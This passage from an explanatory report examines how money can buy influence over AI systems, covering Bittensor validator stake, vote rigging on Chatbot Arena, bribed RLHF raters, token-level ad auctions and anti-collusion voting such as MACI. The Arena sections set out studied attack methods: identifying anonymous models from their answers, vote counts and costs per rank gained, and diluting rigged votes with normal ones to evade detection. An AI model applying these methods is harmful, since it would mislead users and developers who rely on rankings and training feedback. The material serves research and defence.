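Bittensor's *Releases* lists an upcoming method called Null Consensus that would make this cheaper. In subnets that chose to adopt it, the validator with the largest stake would set the miners' pay, and validators would earn in proportion to stake alone. Gus would then need only 16 more units to overtake Eli and give model C 70%, and he would lose no earnings by disagreeing with everyone else.

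### Copied scores and withheld pay

A validator can also profit without testing any models. In the example, someone with a small stake could submit the published caps as scores, scaled up to add to 1. Bittensor would cut these scores back to the caps, which add to 0.8, while Eli's scores and Gus's scores each add to only 0.6 after the cuts. The copier would earn a third more per unit of stake than either of them.

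Bittensor has two defences against score copying. Bittensor's *Validating* explains that subnets can have validators submit encrypted scores that the blockchain reveals later, so copiers have only old scores to work from. *Consensus-based Weights* describes another feature, which helps validators who spot a good miner early to earn more from it. Encryption does little against bribery, because a buyer can wait until the scores are revealed and check them before paying.

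Validators sometimes assign the miners' pay to the subnet's owner. The blockchain withholds such payments, so validators can also use this method to avoid paying miners who do nothing useful. On 27 July 2026, 35 of the 128 subnets withheld all of their miners' pay in this way, and the average share withheld was about 43%, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)*. The figures do not show how many owners had good reason to withhold pay.

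Bittensor's *Code of Conduct* explains that if enough stake supports withholding pay, the remaining validators must follow or lose income, even if they object. Bittensor presents this as an advantage because a well-meaning majority can discipline the rest, but a bought majority would have the same power.

### Would a validator's own losses keep it honest?

Bittensor's argument is that validators will score honestly because dishonesty costs them money. They earn less if they disagree with the majority, and the tokens they own will fall in value if they damage a subnet.

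Bittensor tested the first part of this argument in simulations with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. A dishonest group gave its own miners whatever scores it liked. An honest group with 60% of the stake kept its share over time if its miners deserved at least 60% of the total score and the validators' opinions did not vary. The requirement rose to 67% with moderate variation and 73% with more, because biased scores are then harder to tell from honest disagreement.

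In the simulations, most of the stake is honest, and the only gains and losses counted are those inside the network. This leaves out buyers who can profit elsewhere. Suppose the validators of a medical chatbot subnet hold $500,000 of stake. A supplement seller buys slightly more than that and gives the highest scores to models that recommend its pills. Users notice, and the subnet's token falls by 40%. The seller loses about $200,000 on the stake, so the plan pays off if it brings in more than that in extra profit, even without counting any validator rewards.

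The loss deters validators less when they vote with other people's tokens. A validator that owned a tenth of that stake would lose $20,000, and its backers would lose $180,000. The backers can move their stake, but they first have to notice that the scores are biased.

Hedging could remove most of the remaining risk. TAO Daily's *A Lot Has Been Happening in Bittensor Lately, Let's Unpack Them* reports that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves wants people to be able to borrow subnet tokens and sell them short, to make the market harder to manipulate. Short selling would also let a validator bet against the token that gives it votes, much as Perry hedged its Mylan shares.

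Paying validators to agree with the majority also exposes them to the P + epsilon attack that Buterin described.

### How concentrated is the stake?

An honest majority is easier to corrupt when it consists of only a few people. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets that were active between March 2023 and February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake on the median subnet, and less than half on only three subnets.

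In more than half of the subnets, a coalition of fewer than 1% of wallets would have been enough to control 51% of the stake. Medium-sized subnets typically needed 1% to 2%. These percentages slightly understate the size of the coalitions because the wallet count includes miners who had little stake and no role in scoring, but one person can own several wallets, so fewer people may have been needed. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

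The correlation between validators' stake and their rewards ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95, and Lui and Sun conclude that rewards depend too little on quality. But the rules pay validators in proportion to stake, so the correlation would be high even if every validator were honest and careful. Their measure of a validator's performance is also of limited help because it records agreement with the other validators, so someone who bought a majority of the stake would raise their own score.

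Miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with their performance (0.10 to 0.30). Lui and Sun infer that a miner's own stake drives its earnings. But their formula for miners' pay does not include the miner's own stake, so the correlation may instead arise because successful miners keep their earnings as stake.

Of several remedies tested on the same data, basing miners' pay on performance alone did the most to strengthen the link between performance and pay. It raised the correlation by 0.36 but almost eliminated the link between pay and stake. A 20% bonus for performance raised the correlation between performance and pay by only 0.009.

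Lui and Sun's preferred defence against a takeover is to cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile of wallets. This would raise the share of wallets needed for control to about 20%. Gentler formulas that shrink large stakes made a takeover only two to three times as hard. But the test held each wallet's stake fixed, and a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another blockchain AI project, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor compares.

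The data end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, called alpha. Since then, a buyer has been able to concentrate on one subnet by buying its alpha, so the figures may not describe the network in late 2026.

### How each subnet's share is set

The scores determine who gets paid within a subnet. Until February 2025, the 64 validators with the most stake voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* points out that far fewer than 64 decided the result in practice, because votes were weighted by stake. As the number of subnets grew, validators also had trouble evaluating them all.

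The February 2025 upgrade replaced this vote with market prices. A subnet whose alpha traded at a higher price received more TAO. In November 2025, Bittensor switched to the amount of TAO people staked in each subnet minus the amount they withdrew, averaged with a half-life of 30 days, according to Taostats' *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow*. It returned to prices in June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Emission*. A month later, another upgrade removed an adjustment that had given older subnets less TAO than newer ones with the same price (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*).

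Under the rules in force in late 2026, the calculation starts with a subnet's average alpha price over time as a share of all subnets' prices. It then reduces the share of subnets that withhold miners' pay. The result, *s*, passes through a gate that favours the leading subnets:

final share is proportional to *s* × 1/(1 + (θ/*s*)³)

By default, θ is the 32nd-largest value of *s*. A subnet with *s* equal to θ keeps half its weight, one at twice θ keeps 89%, and one at half θ keeps 11%. *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) introduced the gate with a slightly different θ. Bittensor calculated in it that the top eight subnets' combined share would rise from 32.8% to 52.7%.

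Buying alpha therefore gives the buyer more weight in scoring and can raise the subnet's share of new TAO by pushing up the price. Near the gate, a 10% increase in a subnet's *s* brings it roughly 26% more TAO. A brief price spike has little effect because the rule uses an average, but a lasting purchase counts. The buyer also still owns the tokens afterwards, unlike someone who pays a bribe on Curve.

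Validators regained some influence over subnets in July 2026. People who stake TAO directly were earning about 983 TAO a day from the subnets, and their validators could now choose which subnet tokens to hold those earnings in. Yuma, one of the largest validators, had opposed the plan, warning that validators could favour subnets they had already invested in or that quietly offered them incentives. An August release let each validator put at most a sixteenth into any one subnet. A September plan replaced validators' choice of tokens with limited trading, which would initially be disabled.

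### What a buyer could change in a model

A buyer with a majority of the stake on a subnet can change which models earn money, and therefore which models providers train and offer to the public. The supplement seller could do this without altering any model directly. Miners would see that answers recommending supplements earned more, and would retrain their models or switch to others that gave such answers. Miners who refused would earn less and might leave.

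Buying scores works best where quality is a matter of opinion. Medical advice is much harder to check automatically than file storage, where outsiders can check whether a file is still there. A bought score on a storage subnet would misdirect money without changing how any AI system behaves.

Scores could also influence the training of a new model. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* describes Covenant-72B, a language model that more than 70 independent contributors trained through the network. In a project like this, someone who controlled the scores could reward contributors for submitting slanted training work.

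A buyer of stake cannot change a model already in use elsewhere, or the refusal policy of a company that doesn't depend on Bittensor for income. Customers can leave the subnet, and miners who earn more from customers than from tokens can ignore the scores.

A subnet's owner controls its task, and since July 2026 a buyer has been able to take over that role too. The subnet must be at least a year old, and the challenger must lock up enough alpha, for long enough, to pass 18% of the eligible tokens and overtake the current owner. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates the median cost of a takeover at 3,915 TAO, or about $740,000 at the July price. Of the 88 subnets old enough to qualify, five would cost less than 1,000 TAO to take over, while on 21 the market could not supply enough tokens in one purchase.

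Locked tokens gain influence slowly, as Bittensor's *Conviction locks* explains. A challenger who permanently locks 20% of the eligible tokens needs about 99 days to pass the 18% mark, and the owner can respond at any time by locking more. As of August, no challenger was ahead of an owner on any qualifying subnet. Even a successful challenger might gain little, because validators can refuse to support the new owner's task, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*.

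### How much is decided by vote

Scoring is the closest thing Bittensor has to an election, because token holders do not vote on the network's rules. Bittensor's *Governance* states that rule changes go through an account controlled by three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which maintains the network. Someone who bought a majority of the stake on every subnet still could not change κ, the share of stake needed to support a score.

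Critics see this as too much central control. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left the network in April 2026. Its founder accused Steeves of cutting off the company's token income. Steeves denied having the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The foundation did stop issuing tokens to 57 subnets that June, on the grounds that they had no working code or were not paying miners. Steeves has said Bittensor is deliberately not yet fully decentralised. For now, this central power protects the network from a buyer, provided the people who hold the keys use it well.

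Other blockchain AI projects also use stakes or scores to decide who gets paid. *SoK: Blockchain-Based Decentralized AI (DeAI)*, a survey by Lui, Sun, Shah and colleagues, lists Commune AI as another user of Yuma Consensus. Vana's validators score contributed training data using estimates of how much the data improve a model. Fraction AI combines stakes with contributors' reputations. A purchased stake may have less effect where payment depends on a measured improvement than where it depends on a validator's opinion. In all of these projects, stakes or scores influence a model's behaviour through payments, whereas Botto's community votes train its taste model more directly.

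By mid-2026, Bittensor had designed a voting system but not introduced it. The three keyholders would first approve a proposal, and then up to 32 reviewers could cancel it if at least 51% objected. Half of the reviewers' seats would go to the owners of the top subnets, ranked by token price, and half to the validators with the most stake. A rich enough buyer could therefore acquire seats of either kind, but 17 seats would only let the buyer block changes that the keyholders had approved.

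## Paid votes and ratings in ranking and training language models

A validator on Bittensor needs stake to score an AI model, but people can vote on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, without owning anything. The site, now called Arena, opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to rank the models.

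A high rank is worth money to a model's developer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that such rankings affect which models people use, which companies get funding and how much developers earn. Mousterou (2025) noted that the betting site Polymarket was using the ranking to settle bets on which AI model would be top at the end of January 2025. Anyone with a large enough bet therefore also had a reason to buy votes.

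### How votes become a score

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are *a* and *b*:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning a battle. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. The site calculates the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so a model's rank can change because of battles between other models.

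Suppose voters have never compared models A and B directly, but have compared each with model C 100 times. A won 60 of its comparisons and B won 64, which puts B about 30 points ahead. If someone adds seven votes for C over B, B's win rate drops to 59.8% and A overtakes it without any new votes on A.

### Telling the models apart

Hiding the models' names is an important protection, because paid voters can't favor a model unless they know which answer it wrote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that this protection is weak. Asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's family more than 90% of the time, although Arena already discarded votes when an answer named the model.

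They therefore trained simple programs to recognise a model from the words in its answers. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models. With well-chosen prompts, the programs identified most models with over 95% accuracy. Prompts about mathematics or in languages other than English worked especially well.

Huang and colleagues estimated that collecting answers from 30 models would cost $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. If the site had no defences, this would be almost the entire cost of an attack. A company promoting its own model could attack even more cheaply by recording the model's answers or hiding a statistical pattern in them.

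### How many votes change a rank

Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. Their attacker voted only when the program detected the target model.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

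Paid voters would spend most of their time waiting for the target model to appear. At 10 cents per battle, moving a model from second to first would cost $4,500, and moving it from fifth to first would cost $20,600. A company whose sales depend on the ranking could easily afford either. Because the site reveals the models' names after each vote, the voters could send the buyer screenshots to prove how they voted.

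*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a battle. Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models, so each appeared in only about 1% of battles. The paper's program tries to identify both models in every battle and casts the vote that helps the target most, even if the target isn't involved. When every model was correctly identified, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who acted only when the target appeared. The method gained at least five places even when the target never appeared.

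Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, although their main tests used 20,000. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the program had to guess the models' names, the target model rose five places on average. It rose three when the attacker could see only the published scores, not the full voting record.

Neither team interfered with the real ranking. In early 2025 the site said it knew of no attempts at manipulation, but votes spread over many accounts would have been hard to spot.

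Fleisig and colleagues describe a way to raise a model's rank without dishonest votes. Some models do unusually well in particular languages, so a buyer can pay people to write prompts in those languages and vote for whichever answer they prefer. In a test on 100,000 real votes, one model rose from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added battles in Hungarian. As few as 500 extra battles could change a model's rank. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so Arena's main text ranking, with over 5 million votes, would require about 25,000.

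Developers can also move a target model up the ranking by entering more models. Adding ten copies of a model that usually loses to the target but often beats its rivals raised some targets by up to 15 places. Combining this with well-chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

### What the defences can stop

Limits on how often each account can vote force an attacker to use more accounts, and requiring a login makes each account more expensive. The site can also reject repeated prompts. If the attacker had to spend $2.20 on a new prompt for every battle, moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000. But Min and colleagues' program could identify models from prompts it had never seen, with about 79% accuracy among 25 models, so a skilled attacker would probably pay much less.

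Another defence is to look for people whose votes differ from what the ranking predicts. An attacker can avoid suspicion by following the published ranking in battles that don't matter. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who follows them too closely stands out, but this also misleads honest readers. Min and colleagues found that casting about 20% normal votes reduced detection to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the improvement in rank.

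Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for models that were expected to lose. Even at the strictest setting, the target model gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard many honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by weak models. With this formula, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly. To stop people from flooding the site with prompts in one language, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

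Huang and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who hired many real people.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several changes since these studies. In September 2025, the site began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filter for revealed names more consistently and began removing duplicate votes on images and videos. Since March, only the person who wrote a video prompt has been able to vote on the results. In May, Arena began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary chats, which gives an attacker more honest votes to outweigh. A ranking of AI agents, launched in June, also uses signs of satisfaction, such as whether people download the finished files. Paid users could fake these signs too, but this would take longer than clicking on an answer.

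A developer can also improve its chances of a high ranking without paying voters, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the best scorer. Arena (2026) allows companies to test several unreleased versions privately, with at least 1,000 votes on each. After 1,000 evenly matched battles, luck typically moves a score by about 11 points, so the best of ten identical versions would look about 17 points better than it was. To correct for this, Arena labels such scores preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. The released version may also differ from the one people tested, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, according to Willison.

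Arena sells evaluations to model developers, among others. This gives it a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that any developer has bought a better rank.

### When raters exaggerate

Ratings can also change the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly, so each comparison acts as a small vote on how the model should behave.

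Suppose three raters decide how readily a chatbot should give specific medical advice, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Hana wants 30, Ivo wants 40 and Jun wants 50. Each prefers a result closer to their own number.

| What the raters report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Hana 30, Ivo 40, Jun 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Hana 30, Ivo 40, Jun 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Hana 0, Ivo 40, Jun 80 | 40 | 40 |

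If the developer uses the average, Jun can get exactly what he wants by reporting 80. Hana can cancel this out by reporting 0, but then the developer no longer knows what either of them thinks. If the developer uses the median (the middle number), Jun gains nothing by exaggerating. He can change the result only by reporting less than 40, which would move it further from what he wants.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Even one dishonest rater can cause the trained model to end up far from what the group wants.

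Making the procedure strategyproof can lead to a worse policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do *k* times worse than the best possible policy, though the loss will often be smaller. One reason for the loss is that a strategyproof method can't simply give more weight to raters who say they care more. Suppose two raters would each gain 1 from policy A, and a third would gain 10 from policy B. Policy B is better for the group overall, but a majority vote chooses A. If the developer instead added up the gains that raters claimed, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

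One compromise is a "pessimistic median" method, where "pessimistic" means assuming the worst about answers with little data. The method is only approximately strategyproof, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and ratings grow, provided the ratings cover enough kinds of answers.

### Why an honest rater can still take a bribe

Under a strategyproof method, raters can't get a better result by lying, but a bribe still gives them a reason to lie because the buyer pays for the rating itself. Using the median may even make raters cheaper to bribe, because Jun, like any voter who isn't pivotal, loses nothing by reporting 80.

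Using the median may force a buyer to bribe more people. Suppose 101 raters all want 40, and the buyer can bribe some of them to report 100.

| Raters bribed | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 50.1 | 40 |
| 50 | 69.7 | 40 |
| 51 | 70.3 | 100 |

The median fully protects against up to 50 bribed raters but gives no protection once 51 are bribed. At $5 each, bribing 51 raters would cost $255 and move the median to 100, while the same money would move the average only to about 70. The average is therefore safer against a buyer who can afford to bribe a majority of raters.

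When raters disagree more, the buyer can shift the median rating by bribing fewer of them, because some already want a result close to the buyer's. The developer can compare paid ratings with a trusted sample, at least on questions of fact.

### An auction for the next word

Some researchers have proposed selling influence openly, with the money going to the model's owner instead of the voters. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Duetting and colleagues (2023) designed an auction for the text that a model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token.

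Each bidder in the auction submits a bid and its own language model, which gives the bidder's preferred probabilities for the next token. The auctioneer combines these probabilities, draws the token and charges the bidders.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sore knee, and the next word will be either "VitaFlex", the name of a supplement, or "exercise". A supplement seller wants "VitaFlex" to have an 80% chance and bids 3 cents. A gym wants it to have a 10% chance and bids 1 cent. A simple rule averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids, which gives "VitaFlex" a 62.5% chance. If the seller had bid 1 cent, the chance would have been 45%.

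Duetting and colleagues show that auctions with certain desirable properties are equivalent to ones in which a higher bid moves the probabilities towards what the bidder wants. This lets them adapt the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In the example, the seller would pay the lowest bid that would have produced the same word. Suppose the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "VitaFlex" if the number is below 0.625. If it draws 0.5, a bid of about 1.33 cents would have been enough, so the seller pays that amount. If it draws 0.05, the word would have appeared without the seller's bid, so the seller pays nothing.

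An auction is truthful if bidders do best by bidding what the result is worth to them. If a word is worth 3 cents to the seller, bidding more can only win extra words that cost more than 3 cents, and bidding less can only lose words that would have cost less than that. An auction can be truthful in this sense and still lead the chatbot to give a false answer, such as one claiming that VitaFlex helps sore knees when it doesn't.

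In this example, the seller can also gain by misstating the probabilities it wants. If it asks for 100% instead of 80%, the chance of "VitaFlex" rises to 77.5%, much closer to the 80% it wants. Jun used the same trick on the average rating.

Running an auction for every word is also cumbersome. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) suggests letting advertisers bid on a finished answer instead, which requires much less communication.

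### Charging groups for fine-tuning

A developer could also charge for influence over fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to particular uses. Suppose three groups want different refusal policies. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard method in economics, each group states how much its preferred policy is worth to it, and the developer chooses the policy with the highest total. The developer then charges each group for the loss its participation causes the others.

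| Group | Preferred policy | Value to the group | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chain | Strict | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| School publisher | Strict | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Supplement sellers | Loose | $70,000 | $0 |

The strict policy wins by $80,000 to $70,000. Without the hospital chain, the loose policy would have won and the sellers would have gained $70,000. Because the chain took part, the publisher gained $30,000 instead, so the chain pays the $40,000 difference. The sellers could win by claiming that the loose policy was worth more than $80,000 to them, but they would then pay $80,000 for a policy worth $70,000 to them.

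The sellers can get around this by registering as two groups that each claim $100,000. The loose policy then wins by $200,000 to $80,000. Neither group changes the result on its own, because the other's claim alone would win, so neither pays anything. As with Dal Bó's bribe, the large payment never comes due. To prevent this, the developer would have to verify that the groups were independent.

Neither design counts the interests of people who do not bid. If each of the chatbot's 500,000 users would lose $1 under the loose policy, they would lose $500,000 in total, more than three times what the policy is worth to all three groups combined. But someone who would lose $1 has little reason to read about refusal policies, let alone bid on them.

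The company could bid on its users' behalf. In the knee example, it could enter its own model with a weight equal to a 4-cent bid. If that model never recommended VitaFlex, the chance of that word appearing would fall from 62.5% to about 31%. But the company would choose the weight, and a lower one would make advertisers' bids more effective and might bring in more money.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

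OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT at the start of 2026, according to KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026). By October, advertisers in 63 countries could buy them, bidding per click or per thousand views, as Torossian reports in *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A language model uses the whole conversation to infer what the user wants, and the system then runs an auction for sponsored placements, as Osmundson explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

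These advertisers buy space around an answer, while bidders in a token auction pay to change the answer itself. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI has also tested ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, a user can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. The business doesn't need to influence ChatGPT's own answers if it can persuade people to ask its agent instead.

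Ads in ChatGPT have a potential audience of 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Those users do not vote on which ads are acceptable. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and now allowed some health ads. If the rules allow ads for its products, a supplement seller could buy an ad instead of bribing raters or voters.

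## Ballots designed so that a sold vote cannot be proved

A buyer of Arena votes can ask for screenshots, and a buyer of DAO votes can usually look up how the sellers voted. Without such evidence, the buyer would have to trust that the sellers voted as agreed.

Some sellers would still keep their promise, especially if they didn't care about the result. Suppose a buyer pays 10 cents each for 1,000 votes, and 750 sellers vote as agreed while 250 vote against the buyer. The buyer has spent $100 for a net lead of 500 votes, or 20 cents per vote of the lead. That price rises as more sellers prefer the other side and vote for it.

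Secrecy is much more effective against the pivotal bribe. Dal Bó's buyer could capture a 101-member board for $101, but had to know who had voted yes. A buyer who can't see the ballots can still promise to pay certain members if the change passes, however they vote. But each member would lose $1,000 from the change, so winning over 51 of them this way costs $1,001 each, or $51,051 in total.

### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

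Nobody can see into a voting booth, so people can say whatever they like about how they voted. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that earlier cryptographic voting systems lacked this protection because they gave voters receipts that could prove their choices to others. In a receipt-free system, voters have no such proof, even if they want it or a buyer asks for it.

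Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson showed in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005) that a buyer can sway a vote even when voters get no receipt showing how they voted. If anyone can see who took part, the buyer can pay opponents to stay away. The buyer can also have opponents submit random ballots. Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters oppose a looser refusal policy and the other 200 support it. If all 800 opponents vote at random, about 400 of their votes go to the policy, and it passes by roughly 600 to 400. The buyer can also acquire voters' secret keys and vote in their place.

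Coercion resistance covers all of these attacks, and its test is harder to pass. The test begins with a coin toss that the buyer can't see. If the coin lands heads, the voter gives the buyer a fake key and secretly votes as she likes. If it lands tails, she hands over her real key and doesn't vote. The buyer can use the key and study everything the election publishes, and then guesses which way the coin fell. The system is coercion-resistant if the buyer guesses essentially no better than someone who saw only the final totals.

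Even if every ballot stays secret, the published totals can still reveal what a voter did. Juels and colleagues note that if a buyer knows 100 other people will vote, a turnout of 101 shows that the targeted voter took part too. When votes are weighted by tokens, the totals can also reveal how someone voted. In the ten-holder DAO, the 325 votes against the looser policy can only have come from Ada's 250 tokens and one small holder's 75, so the total would expose Ada's vote.

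### One sold vote under MACI

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is a blockchain voting system that lets people secretly cancel votes they have sold. Buterin's *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (2019) set out the original design. Suppose the ten-holder DAO adopts it, and a supplement seller bribes Cy, who opposes the looser policy, to vote yes.

Cy first registers a public key, which everyone can see. The matching private key lets Cy sign messages. Whoever runs the register should check that Cy is eligible and could produce the private key on demand. Cy also puts down a deposit that anyone with the private key can take, which discourages Cy from sharing the key.

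While the poll is open, anyone can post encrypted messages on the blockchain. Each message either casts a vote or replaces a key, and only an official called the coordinator can read it. Cy posts three messages.

| Cy's message | Signed with | What the buyer knows | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | Key 1 | The message says yes, because Cy has proved it | Records a yes |
| Replace key 1 with key 2 | Key 1 | Somebody posted a message | Replaces the key |
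| Vote no | Key 2 | Somebody posted a message | Changes the vote to no |

When the poll closes, the coordinator processes the messages in order, ignoring any not signed with the voter's current key. Cy's vote counts as a no. Cy can prove that the first message says yes, but can't prove that no other message cancelled it. If the buyer had asked for the private key, Cy could have replaced it beforehand and handed over the old, useless one.

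The coordinator then publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the rules were applied correctly to every message, without revealing the contents of any message. Anyone can check the proof, so the coordinator can't leave out Cy's last vote or invent a total.

People who replied to Buterin's post found gaps in the design. Whoever posts the first message can show that no earlier message replaced their key. That person could vote yes, replace the key with one that nobody holds, and show the buyer both messages. Buterin answered that voting software could replace everyone's key as soon as the poll opened, so nobody could count on being first. Deposits could also give a voter proof, because reclaiming one with the original key would show that the voter had never replaced it.

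Another reader suggested that a buyer could install monitoring software on sellers' computers or point a camera at their screens. Buterin replied that MACI would be useful even if it stopped only bribes that work entirely online, and that a monitored seller could vote from a different computer.

### What the coordinator can see and do

MACI resists collusion only if its coordinator is honest, according to *Welcome to MACI* by Privacy and Scaling Explorations (PSE), the Ethereum Foundation team that maintains the system. The coordinator can decrypt every vote, share the results with a buyer, or refuse to finish the count (ctrlc03, 2025, *MACI research problems*). A buyer who bribed this one person would have proof of how everyone voted.

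*MACI v3 Design proposal* suggests splitting the coordinator's key among several guardians, such as rival political parties. No one could read a vote until every guardian had released their part, which they would do only after the poll closed. Contrary to the proposal, the coordinator could still help a buyer, because the buyer can promise to pay after the count, when the coordinator can read every ballot and report who complied.

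*Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes letting voters switch to a new key that the coordinator cannot link to the old one. This would protect voters' privacy from a dishonest coordinator, but a willing seller could still identify their key to the buyer and have the coordinator confirm the vote.

A voting system can also add encrypted votes together and decrypt only the total. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting* describes a working version, but its coordinator still holds a key that could open a single ballot. A stronger system would need to split the key among several parties, who would count the votes together without any of them seeing a ballot. A buyer would then have to corrupt enough of those parties to open the ballots. PSE is researching this approach for MACI's fourth version.

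### What MACI's later versions have shown

The software has moved away from the original design. ctrlc03 wrote in January 2025 that key changes were not really implemented, because the coordinator read messages in reverse order. If a voter sent a key change last, the coordinator would read it first, and it would cancel the voter's earlier votes.

*MACI v3 Design proposal* recommends removing key changes, because a buyer could use a smart contract to make voters register and switch to the buyer's key in a single step, leaving them no chance to cheat the buyer. Without key changes, a seller who kept a copy of the key could still try to override the buyer's votes, and the buyer could not be sure of preventing it.

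For the third version, the developers planned to have voters join each poll anonymously with a fresh key. This makes votes harder to trace, but a voter could sell the key for one poll without giving up anything in later polls. The proposal would therefore derive every poll key from the voter's main secret, so that selling one key would give away all of them.

MACI has mostly been used for votes on funding public goods, such as those run by clr.fund, which adopted it in 2021. PSE has worked on a version for DAOs that use Aragon's software, and its *MACI Product Roadmap* sets a goal of using MACI in national elections by 2030. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* places MACI's third version among the five most mature of the 12 systems it compares. None of this shows how much bribery MACI has prevented, because a seller who cheats a buyer leaves no public trace.

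Hiding votes also makes software errors harder to notice. Liao and Kumar (2025), in *Code Review and Security Assessment For MACI V3*, found 18 problems, one of them critical. In polls that checked eligibility with Semaphore, a tool for proving group membership anonymously, one person could use a single identity to register from several blockchain addresses and vote several times. Other flaws might have let the count accept forged votes.

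The audit also found that the contract for joining a poll did not check whether a voter's public key was mathematically valid. A similar missing check had caused a bug in an earlier version. The developers fixed all 18 problems, but a community that can't inspect individual ballots depends heavily on someone finding such errors before a vote.

### Why temporary secrecy leaves the buyer a receipt

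Arbitrum's shielded voting hides votes only while a poll is open. Arbitrum DAO's *Should the DAO Default to using Shielded Voting for Snapshot Votes?* (2024) explains that people can see who has voted but not which option they chose. After the poll closes, the system publishes every choice.

Shielded voting hides votes until the poll closes, which makes it harder to copy the majority, to give up because the result looks settled, or to wait for a running total before deciding how to vote. But it barely affects a buyer, whose smart contract can hold the bribe until the poll closes and then check the published votes. Shielding was the default for elections on Snapshot when LobbyFi rented out its bloc in April 2025. A buyer can also pay people not to vote and check, even while the poll is open, that they haven't.

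Arbitrum's members were divided from the start. In the August 2024 poll, 42.6% of the votes were for rejecting shielding, 36.7% for shielding elections only, and 20% for shielding every Snapshot vote, so a majority favored some form of shielding.

The results were disappointing even for late voting. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) reports that 51.83% of voting power in shielded elections arrived in the final 24 hours, compared with 41.59% in public ones. Delegates with more than 100,000 votes accounted for most of the increase. The sample is small, and Entropy thinks the DAO's new voting schedule may partly explain the difference. Delegates could reveal their choices in the forum, so well-connected delegates may have known more than others about how a vote was going. Entropy proposed letting the organisers of each election decide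 whether to use shielding.

According to Arbitrum DAO's *Delegate Code of Conduct + Formalizing the DAO's Operations*, the DAO could not shield votes in elections held directly on the blockchain. These included Security Council elections, where the visible count helped delegates keep blockful off the council.

### Keys that a voter never controlled alone

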